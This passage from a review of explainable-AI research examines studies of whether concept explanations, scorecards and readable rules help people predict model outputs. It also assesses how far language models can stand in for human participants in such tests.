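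A simulation test could use nearly the same materials. After seeing the concept images, participants would predict whether the system would still answer "dangerous" if the person stood in front of a different background. The researchers would need a working model to score these predictions against real behaviour. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) used one in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, and report that concept-based explanations on a real car helped the driver predict its behaviour. Every participant in the railway experiments saw concept images, so the results also can't show whether these images help people more than heatmaps or ordinary examples would.

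The results may be specific to railways, where danger depends heavily on a person's position. Müller points out that actions would matter more for a system that distinguishes fighting from hugging. Professionals might also judge the same scenes differently. *Beyond object identification* reports interviews with 33 train drivers about the cues they use to judge collision risk. According to Müller, drivers pay attention to people's actions, body language and apparent intentions, which the novices mostly ignored. Drivers also draw conclusions from the surroundings, so they might have good reason to want a system to use some background features.

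Irrelevant features are also unusually easy to spot in hand-made sets. Müller and Klausing note that a real system's concept images might all come from rural areas, or all be taken in sunny weather, without any two showing the same place.

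## Scorecards, decision trees and other readable class rules

In the railway experiments, viewers had to infer from a few photographs which features the system used and how they affected its decision. Some researchers instead give people a complete rule for a class, including how its parts combine. In one recent test, people who had studied such a rule correctly predicted 60 per cent of an image network's answers, where guessing would get 50 per cent. Other studies of readable rules and named concepts measured what people liked or how well they did a task with the model's help, and the results often differ.

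### Adding up points for an unnamed class

Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEx*, describe a class with a scorecard. Their software finds recurring parts of pictures, called groups, that help to reproduce the decisions of a vision transformer (a network that processes a picture as a grid of patches). A group earns points if it covers enough of the picture, and the card's answer is "yes" when

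Σ pₖ · 1[aₖ > mₖ] ≥ T

Here *aₖ* is the share of the picture that group *k* covers, *mₖ* is the share it needs, *pₖ* is its number of points and *T* is the total required. The bracketed condition counts as 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't.

On the beagle card, the red group is worth 5 points and four other groups are worth 2 each. A dog needs 6 points to count as a beagle, which takes either the red group and at least one other, or at least three of the other four. On a version of the card with descriptive names, the red group is the top of the head. One beagle scores 11 for its head, paws, ears and back, while a black dog scores 4 for its ears and back.

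Thirty volunteers took part in the user study. For each of three classes, they saw the card and six solved examples. Each example listed the groups found in the photograph, the points and the network's answer. The volunteers then predicted the network's answer for eight new photographs. The researchers never told them that the classes were prairie chicken, beagle and school bus.

Participants were right 65.0 per cent of the time for beagles, 59.6 per cent for school buses and 56.7 per cent for prairie chickens. The prairie chicken result wasn't significantly better than guessing (p = 0.065). That scorecard has the simplest arithmetic, since any one of three groups earns enough points by itself, so adding up the points was probably not the main difficulty. However, participants also had the least practice with prairie chickens, which came first.

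Finding the groups may have been harder. The paper describes marked groups on the solved examples but not on the test photographs. If the test photographs were unmarked, participants had to find each group and estimate its area by eye. The top of a beagle's head has to cover 0.64 per cent of the picture to score points, which is the area of a square about a twelfth as wide as the picture. In the beagle photograph that scores 11, the muzzle scores nothing because it covers 4.21 per cent of the picture and needs 4.82 per cent, a difference too small for anyone to see reliably.

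The table shows how often participants answered "yes" to each type of photograph, across all three classes.

| Photographs | Network's answer | Card's answer | Participants answering "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target class (9) | yes | yes | 79.3% |
| Look-alikes (3) | yes | yes | 63.3% |
| Look-alikes (3) | no | yes | 70.0% |
| Look-alikes (6) | no | no | 46.7% |
| Other objects of the same broad kind (3) | no | no | 54.4% |

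These figures imply that participants agreed with the card on about 65 per cent of the photographs, slightly more often than with the network. They also accepted more of the look-alikes that the card accepts than of those it rejects. This suggests they learned something from the card, but the look-alikes it accepts may simply have looked more like the solved examples. Participants said "yes" to more than half of the other objects, which neither the card nor the network accepts.

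On average, they rated their confidence at 2.67 out of 5 and the ease of working out the rule at 2.50. Neither rating was significantly related to how well they predicted the network.

The study had no comparison group, so the card may have added nothing to the six examples. Someone who applied the card perfectly would have scored 21 out of 24, but so would someone who ignored it, worked out the class from the examples and recognised its members perfectly. Few people can tell a beagle from every similar dog, but participants did poorly even on school buses, which most people can recognise. A group that saw the same examples without the card could have shown whether the card helped or distracted participants, and would have let the researchers calculate a Utility score.

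Even learning the card perfectly might not help people much in predicting how the network classifies similar animals. The beagle cards matched the network on 98.6 per cent of a test balanced between pictures it accepts and pictures it rejects, but most of the rejected pictures were easy. Among the pictures the network rejects from the five most similar classes, the cards correctly rejected only 16 per cent. A reader who trusted the card would expect the network to call most of these dogs beagles. Tredowicz and colleagues acknowledge that being able to inspect a rule doesn't show that people can learn it.

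### Longer explanations of heart-disease risk

Written rules avoid the problem of finding groups in a picture. Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023) tested such rules in *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*. They used small decision trees that predict coronary heart disease by sorting patients through a series of questions about factors such as smoking and cholesterol. These trees are far simpler than a deep image network, and people can read their rules directly.

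The researchers recruited 50 people online and analysed the answers of 49. A per-example explanation gave the rule that applied to one patient. A class-level explanation listed every rule leading to "high risk" and identified the one that applied. Each participant saw both kinds, in easier and harder versions. Before and after reading an explanation, they selected the features they thought mattered to the model. The table shows average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

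| Measure | Per-example, easier | Per-example, harder | Class-level, easier | Class-level, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated understanding | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Rated as too long | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Error in selecting features | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

People found the class-level explanations much longer and made more errors with them, but rated their understanding of how the model would behave for another patient about the same (p = 0.44). The researchers did not run a simulation test, in which people would have had to predict another patient's result. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) did include such a test, in which 340 participants predicted models' outputs for wine and mushrooms using rules, weights or both. The paper describes earlier findings on whether rules or weights help more as conflicting.

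The difference in errors is also hard to interpret because the two kinds of explanation had different answer keys. The correct features were those in the patient's own rule for a per-example explanation, but all the features in the tree for a class-level one. In the paper's example, the model classifies Mr Bender as high risk because of his weight and alcohol consumption, even though he isn't a heavy smoker and his cholesterol isn't high. Another rule in the same tree uses HDL cholesterol. A participant who selected only the four features in Mr Bender's rule would make no errors after the per-example explanation but one after the class-level explanation, even though HDL cholesterol played no part in his result.

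Some of the errors came from the wording. The harder explanations used "even if" for features that seemed to contradict the prediction, such as a healthy weight in a high-risk patient. Roughly half or more of the participants left these features out, although the tree used them. People also confused the different cholesterol measurements.

Sivaprasad and colleagues used software to sort participants into three groups by their ratings and scores. Eleven people preferred and understood the per-example explanations. Another 22 rated the class-level explanations highest, but only by a weak preference. The remaining 16 strongly preferred the class-level explanations but criticised their wording. These 16 made fewer errors with class-level explanations than the group of 22 did. The researchers conclude that many people preferred the longer explanations without fully understanding them.

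This conclusion is plausible, but the groups are weaker evidence for it than they appear. Software that sorts people by their ratings will produce groups with different ratings even if the differences are partly random. Researchers would need to repeat the study to see whether the same people keep the same preferences. Most participants were also under 30, so they had little personal reason to study a model of heart disease in older people.

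*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) also found mixed results. Class-level explanations improved understanding or discouraged excessive trust in some studies, but only added to the workload in others. They tended to help when people had to decide whether to accept a prediction made from data, such as a criminal's risk of reoffending, and helped less when people could check the answer by reading a text.

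### What people prefer to see

Some studies of readable rules measure only which explanation people prefer. In *GNNXEMPLAR* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025), 60 participants compared class-level explanations of graph neural networks, which classify items by their features and their links to other items. For a network that sorted research papers by topic, the rule for "Neural Networks" mentioned citation links to other papers on that topic and terms such as "backpropagation". Each of five questions showed an explanation as text and as a diagram of linked items, and participants chose the text in 200 of 300 comparisons.

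The preference was weaker when the researchers deliberately included a small, simple diagram, with 36 people choosing the text and 24 the diagram. This suggests that participants weren't choosing text automatically. Armgaan and colleagues present the survey as support for the method's interpretability, but nobody had to use the text to predict a classification.

One of their case studies gives a better reason to value the rules. In a dataset of active and inactive website users, inactive users were linked mainly to active ones, but the rule for the "inactive" class described the opposite pattern. When the researchers examined the network's predictions, they found that it was wrongly labelling the neighbours of inactive users as inactive. The rule helped the researchers find a real fault, but the survey didn't test whether participants could do the same.

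Interviews can reveal why people prefer an explanation. In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photographs and recordings. They showed each person four kinds of explanation for three real identifications: a heatmap, a set of similar training photographs, a list of weighted concepts such as "long beak", and a prototype-based explanation that matched parts of the bird to parts of other photographs.

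Fourteen participants named prototypes as a favourite. Participants tended to like the boxes marking the relevant parts of their own photograph, and two said the method matched how they think about birds. Most also liked the concepts, which some compared to the way birders teach one another, but four found them too general. One suggested using birders' terms such as "wingbars". The weights confused some people, including one who asked, "Like is 1.7 good?"

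Participants also wanted different things from an explanation. Fourteen hoped to get better at identifying birds themselves, while others wanted to know when to trust the app or how to take photographs it could identify more easily. An explanation that teaches useful field marks could help people identify birds even if the app relies on other features, but it would then be a poor guide to the app's mistakes. One participant worried that a convincing explanation of a wrong identification would teach beginners the wrong thing.

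The interviews couldn't test how well people understood Merlin because the researchers had no access to its network and made up the explanations. They told participants this. Two participants with some knowledge of AI asked whether the concept explanation meant that the app really detected concepts first and then chose a bird.

### Agreeing with a model and getting the answer right

Some networks work in these two steps. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts from a picture, then uses only those predictions to choose a class. People can see which concepts the model detected in a particular picture, which is a per-example explanation. If they can also change the concepts and see how the output changes, they may work out the rule that connects concepts to classes.

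In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2026) tested such models at Cardiff University with 12 people experienced in dermatology and 104 Blackjack players. They split the players into eight groups of 13. The model suggested a move based on the cards, and some groups also saw its concepts, such as the value of their hand and the dealer's first card. Some could adjust the concepts with sliders.

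Players used sliders to adjust concepts on 60 moves. They agreed with the model on 86.7 per cent of these moves and 77.1 per cent of the others. The researchers treat agreement as a sign of trust, but they counted a match with any suggestion the model made before or after an adjustment, so players who moved the sliders had more chances to agree. Players agreed with the model's first suggestion on 76.7 per cent of the 60 moves, about the same as on moves without adjustments. They may have changed the concepts until the model recommended the move they already wanted.

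Adjusting concepts didn't significantly improve the players' choice of moves (p = 0.27 or 0.195, depending on the comparison), but seeing them may have helped. With the more accurate of two models, players who saw concepts but couldn't adjust them chose the best move 91.0 per cent of the time, against 84.6 per cent for those who saw only the suggestion. With the less accurate model, the figures were 81.4 and 78.1 per cent. Together, these differences gave a one-sided p-value of 0.042. A two-sided test, which also allows for harm, would give about 0.08. The paper's summary mentions only that greater agreement didn't lead to a significant rise in accuracy.

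The dermatology experiment can't show whether concepts help, because every participant saw them. When participants didn't adjust any concepts, they agreed with the model on 81.8 per cent of the images, although the model was right on only 70 per cent of the study's images. Furby and colleagues interpret this as excessive trust in the model.

A larger study used simpler controls and more typical classification tasks. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, asked 363 people to identify fraudulent emails and 342 to tell two species of sparrow apart. Each person classified ten items, eight of which the model got right. The model used six concepts that people could switch on or off. The researchers chose six partly because earlier research had found that people prefer short lists. The table shows how often participants gave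 the correct answer.

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Model's answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Model's answer and adjustable concepts | 83% | 83% |

For emails, all three kinds of support improved accuracy, with no significant differences among them. For sparrows, only the two groups with concepts did significantly better than people working alone. But neither did significantly better than the group that saw just the model's answer, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that the concepts caused the improvement.

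The evidence that adjustable concepts help more than the model's answer alone depends on excluding 30 of the 86 people in that sparrow group, who never changed a concept. The other 56 averaged 86 per cent, significantly more than the 79 per cent for people who saw only the answer (p = 0.049). People who changed concepts may have been more careful to begin with. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the result, because the same exclusion made no difference for emails. But being careful may have helped more with the sparrows, because people could check a concept such as "striped chest" by looking at the bird, while whether an email has an "operational tone" is more a matter of opinion.

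Participants used the sparrow concepts sensibly, changing 33 per cent of those the model had detected incorrectly and only 5 per cent of those it had detected correctly. Working with the concepts also made some people more sceptical. In both tasks, those who changed concepts were less likely than people who saw only the answer to say that the model could outperform a novice.

Predicting a model's output is a different skill from doing a task well with the model's help. The people who saw only the model's answer knew its output, but they still classified about a fifth of the items wrongly. To do better than the model, they also needed to recognise its mistakes. Seeing the model's concepts may have helped people do this with emails. When the model was wrong, people who saw its concepts but could not change them were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for people who saw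 only its answer (p = 0.047). Because the model was wrong on two emails in ten, this improvement would raise overall accuracy by less than three percentage points.

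## Language models standing in for human participants

Simulation tests with people are slow and expensive. *ConSim* used a language model instead of people, and ran more than 23,000 simulation tests of concept explanations for about $7. Class-level concepts did well in some of these tests. However, a replication in September 2026 found that language models can score well without using the explanations, or by using them only to decode the names of the classes.

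### What the simulator sees

The tests use classifiers of text. One reads short biographies and assigns each to one of ten professions, such as surgeon or journalist. Others judge whether a film review is positive or name the emotion in a tweet. The language model that takes the participant's place, called the simulator, was GPT-4o-mini in the main experiment. Its prompt contains up to four parts:

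1. A description of the task and a list of the classes.
2. Class-level concepts, with signs showing how strongly each one counts for or against each class.
3. Twenty texts with the classifier's predictions.
4. The concepts that contributed to each of those 20 predictions.

The simulator then predicts the classifier's output for 20 new texts, without explanations of those texts. Colin and colleagues also withheld explanations at this stage in their experiments with people.

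The prompt describes each concept by the five words that activate it most strongly. In one prompt, "dentist" has two concepts, one described by words such as "dentistry" and "teeth" and the other by "patel", "bangalore", "delhi", "nagar" and "india". A class-level explanation should reveal concepts like the second, since few people would guess that a classifier links Indian names and places with dentists.

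The comparison groups differ in which parts of the prompt they include. The example baseline has only the task description and examples. Adding class-level concepts shows whether they help beyond examples, and then adding the fourth part, per-example explanations, shows whether those help further.

The researchers chose 40 texts for each test, 20 of which the classifier got wrong, and divided them at random between examples and test questions. They expected the simulator to recognise professions well without help, so in some prompts they hid the class names. "Surgeon" became "Class_0", for example, and the simulator had to work out what each label meant from the examples or the concepts.

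### A ranking that held up

Scores from different text collections aren't comparable, so *ConSim* treats each setting as a vote between methods and ranks each method by how many others it beats.

| Rank | Method | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-negative matrix factorisation | Concepts that can only add to one another, as in CRAFT |
| 2 (tied) | Sparse autoencoder | Many patterns, few of them active in any one text |
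| 2 (tied) | Independent component analysis | Patterns that vary independently |
| 4 | Individual activations | Nothing (each activation counts as a concept) |
| 5 | No explanation | |
| 6 | Principal component analysis | The few directions that capture most of the variation |
| 7 | Singular value decomposition | Much the same, without centring the data first |

The two lowest-ranked methods did worse than no explanation. Non-negative factorisation also came first when two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 were tested on a smaller set of prompts.

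When the prompts used real class names, GPT-4o-mini scored no differently with explanations than without them, and the researchers suspected it wasn't using the concepts. When the class names were hidden, explanations clearly raised its scores. Per-example concepts didn't seem to help once GPT-4o-mini had the class-level ones. The zebra experiment showed the opposite pattern, but its per-image charts may have revealed the predictions.

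Antonin Poché led both *ConSim* and its replication, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. In the replication, the researchers kept the same prompt components, again hid the class names, kept the same balance of right and wrong predictions, and reused three of the four text collections. They used different classifiers and a different simulator, Qwen-3.5-9B, and drew 50 random selections of texts from each collection instead of five. They also had to replace non-negative factorisation with a variant that accepts negative activations.

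The broad order stayed the same. Sparse autoencoders ranked first, followed by independent components and the new factorisation. All three ranked above no explanation, and the same two methods were near the bottom. The ranking is therefore fairly reproducible, but this doesn't show that it measures how well an explanation conveys what the classifier does.

### Answering without the explanation

The simplest prompt contains only the task description and the class names. A simulator given this prompt has no information about the classifier, yet it scored above 0.7 on several text collections.

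A simulator can't reach 0.7 just by giving the right answers. The classifier is wrong on half the texts, so a simulator that always gives the true label matches it only on the other half and scores 0.5. On a test of 20 texts, a score of 0.7 requires 14 matches. At most ten can come from texts the classifier gets right, so the simulator must also match at least four of the classifier's ten errors.

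The likely reason is that the same texts mislead both models. The classifier and the simulator may both mistake a surgeon's biography for a physician's if it mentions only a hospital and some insurance plans. The simulator can then predict the classifier's error by making it too.

On film reviews, where the true label is usually obvious, this doesn't happen. The simulators named the true sentiment more than 90 per cent of the time with the most basic prompt, but agreed with the classifier only about half the time, because they were judging the reviews themselves instead of predicting the classifier's output. People can make the same mistake, as they did in the cat-and-horse experiment.

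Even large differences in the concepts barely affected the scores. For a classifier of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described a concept that counts towards "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another gave only a concept that counts against "dentist", with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor". The simulator averaged 0.712 with both methods. Instructing the simulator to reproduce the classifier's output, even when it would otherwise give a different answer, generally lowered its scores.

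The explanations may have contained little useful information, so these results don't prove that the simulators ignored them. The clearest gains were for online comments with labels that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. This fits the idea that explanations matter more when the simulator can't easily classify the text on its own.

### Gains of less than one answer

The replication also tested two kinds of per-example explanation. Word attributions, the textual equivalent of a heatmap, score each word by its effect on the prediction. Written rationales, here produced by a language model, justify the prediction in ordinary sentences. The table shows whether each explanation significantly changed a simulator's score when the class names were visible. The first column compares class-level concepts with the barest prompt, and the others compare explanations with the example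 baseline.

| Simulator | Class-level concepts, no examples | Class-level concepts and examples | Class-level and per-example concepts | Word attributions | Written rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B | higher | higher | higher | higher | no clear change |
| Gemma-4-12B | higher | no clear change | higher | no clear change | no clear change |
| Phi-4 | higher | higher | higher | no clear change | no clear change |
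| Llama-3.1-8B | no clear change | lower | lower | lower | lower |

Concepts did better than the other two kinds of explanation, but for the first three simulators they generally added only one to three percentage points to averages of about 64% to 68%. That is less than the five points a single answer is worth on a 20-text test. The improvements are statistically significant because the researchers ran so many tests.

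Llama-3.1-8B did worse with nearly every explanation than without one. It was also the weakest of the four models at predicting the classifiers, and the researchers suggest that this may explain the reversal. Their suggestion is plausible, but they did not set a rule in advance for excluding a simulator. Someone who had tested only Llama would have concluded that explanations make predictions worse.

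All four simulators are small by the standards of 2026, with at most 15 billion parameters, and they answered without a reasoning step. A more capable model might make better use of the concepts, or it might classify the texts so well without them that they would help even less.

### Concepts that give away the class names

Hiding the class names stops the simulator from answering directly, but it also makes the names useful information. The replication demonstrates this with a deliberately empty explanation called classes-as-concepts, in which each class's only concept is its own name, so the explanation for "surgeon" is "surgeon".

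When the simulator can see the class names, this explanation adds nothing, and its score differed from that of no explanation by only 0.002. When the names are hidden, it reveals that Class_0 means "surgeon". It then scored 0.138 higher than no explanation and 0.022 higher than the sparse autoencoder, the best of the real concept methods.

In a task with three classes, for example, a simulator that sees only the labels Class_0, Class_1 and Class_2, with no examples, can score no better than one in three. Once it can match the labels to professions, it can classify the texts itself. Giving the true label every time would score 0.5, and any mistakes it shares with the classifier would raise the score further. The simulator would therefore gain at least 17 points without learning anything about how the classifier works.

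Examples alone are a poor way to decode the labels, because the classifier is wrong on half of them. When a task has only two classes, an equal mix of right and wrong predictions gives almost no information about which label is which.

Withholding explanations during the test doesn't prevent this form of prediction leakage, because the explanations have already revealed what the labels mean, which helps with every question. Disguising the names within the explanations wouldn't fully solve the problem, since "teeth" identifies dentists almost as well as "dentist" does.

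The clear gains in *ConSim* came from tests with hidden class names, so they may partly reflect how easily the concepts reveal the classes. A concept described by "surgeon", "neurosurgery" and "surgery" makes its class easy to identify. The concept of Indian names and places would help less, although it is more informative about the classifier. This doesn't explain the whole ranking, because sparse autoencoders also came first in the replication when the class names were visible, ahead of the other concept methods by 0.013 to 0.018.

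The researchers recommend including an empty explanation like this one whenever the names are hidden. They also recommend using several simulators, reporting the results for each, and choosing unfamiliar or difficult tasks that a language model can't easily solve by itself. They further suggest including more of the classifier's errors. If the classifier had mislabelled 80 per cent of the test texts, a simulator that always gave the true label would score only 0.2. But in a task with two classes, always giving the wrong label would score 0.8, and a simulator might learn to do this from the examples.

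### Do people respond in the same way?

*ConSim* acknowledges that it has no proof that people would rank the methods as language models do. Neither *ConSim* nor the replication recruited human participants. As evidence that language models are a reasonable substitute, *ConSim* cites *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024), which had seven language models take a user study that compared two kinds of explanation. The models reproduced most of the user study's conclusions, but this was a single study, and some models matched people better than others.

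*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* allows a more direct comparison between people and language models. 28 people saw GPT-4's answer to a yes/no question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and predicted how GPT-4 would answer an altered version of the question. They made a prediction before seeing GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and another after seeing it. Two language models of different strength, called judges, did a similar task with explanations from GPT-4 and two other models.

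The explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15. People's accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance, but their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Anyone relying on the judges would have concluded that the explanations were very helpful, when they mainly made people more confident.

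The scoring may explain part of the judges' gains. On one type of question, the weaker judge scored 40.5 per cent without explanations, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The study also reports how often each judge answered, so declining to answer probably counted as an error. If so, some of the improvement came from judges guessing more often once they had an explanation.

People and a judge gave the same answer to about 60 per cent of the questions that both saw. This is little better than chance, since two people who were each right 61 per cent of the time, and whose mistakes were unrelated, would agree on about 53 per cent of yes/no questions.

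Explanations can also help a judge by giving it information about the task. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked GPT-5-mini to predict how other language models would answer questions about a passage. When GPT-5-mini saw the step-by-step reasoning that Llama-3-8B had written for one question, its predictions of Llama's answers to another question improved by 24.0 percentage points. The same reasoning improved its predictions of other models' answers by 18.2 points on average, so about three-quarters of the benefit was not specific to Llama. The reasoning probably helped GPT-5-mini understand the passage, and models that understand a passage tend to give the same answers.

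Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) report the most favourable evidence in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*. They adapted five published human studies for 14 language models and compared how people and models ranked the explanations. The average correlation was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, and each model's average was positive.

That figure is less impressive than it seems, because three of the five studies compared only three conditions. Three conditions have six possible orders, and half of them correlate positively with the human order. None of the studies was a simulation test of an image or text classifier, and only one included explanations that describe a model as a whole. In that study, healthcare professionals used rules and importance scores, information about the training data, or both to improve a model that predicts diabetes. The average correlation was 0.57, and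 two of the 14 language models had negative correlations.

Kenny and colleagues explain that a language model's scores can be quite wrong and still rank two explanations correctly, as long as its errors are similar for both. The ranking will match the human one if the difference between the two errors is smaller than the difference between the human scores.

If a simulator overestimates the human score by 10 points for people who see only examples and by 4 points for people who see concepts, it understates the advantage of concepts by 6 points. On the wolf task, where CRAFT's concepts beat examples by 23 points, it would show a 17-point advantage. For the scene classifier, where the shortest concept list beat examples by 4.8 points, it would wrongly show examples ahead. The language models did reproduce large differences between human groups more often than small ones, so they are most dependable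 for effects that a small human study could also detect.

Kenny and colleagues also advise particular caution with text classification. One of their tasks used biographies from the same collection as *ConSim*. The language models did so well on this task without help that explanations had little room to improve their answers, and the researchers left it out of their main results.

Some human difficulties won't show up in these tests. Long concept lists can overwhelm people, who may also forget what they have learned, while a language model has the whole prompt available for every answer. Running the model thousands of times measures precisely how that one model responds, but it doesn't reproduce the differences between people, so a significant result in *ConSim* doesn't show how much human participants would vary.

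Kenny and colleagues suggest using language models to narrow down a set of explanations before testing the best ones on people. This would save money, but a method that helps people and not language models would be dropped before people tried it. Researchers could use the wolf and fox tests to check how often that happens, since hundreds of people have already taken them and current language models can process photographs. A language model that can stand in for people should benefit from CRAFT's concepts on the wolf test but not on the fox test. Researchers would need new photographs, because the published results may be in the models' training data.
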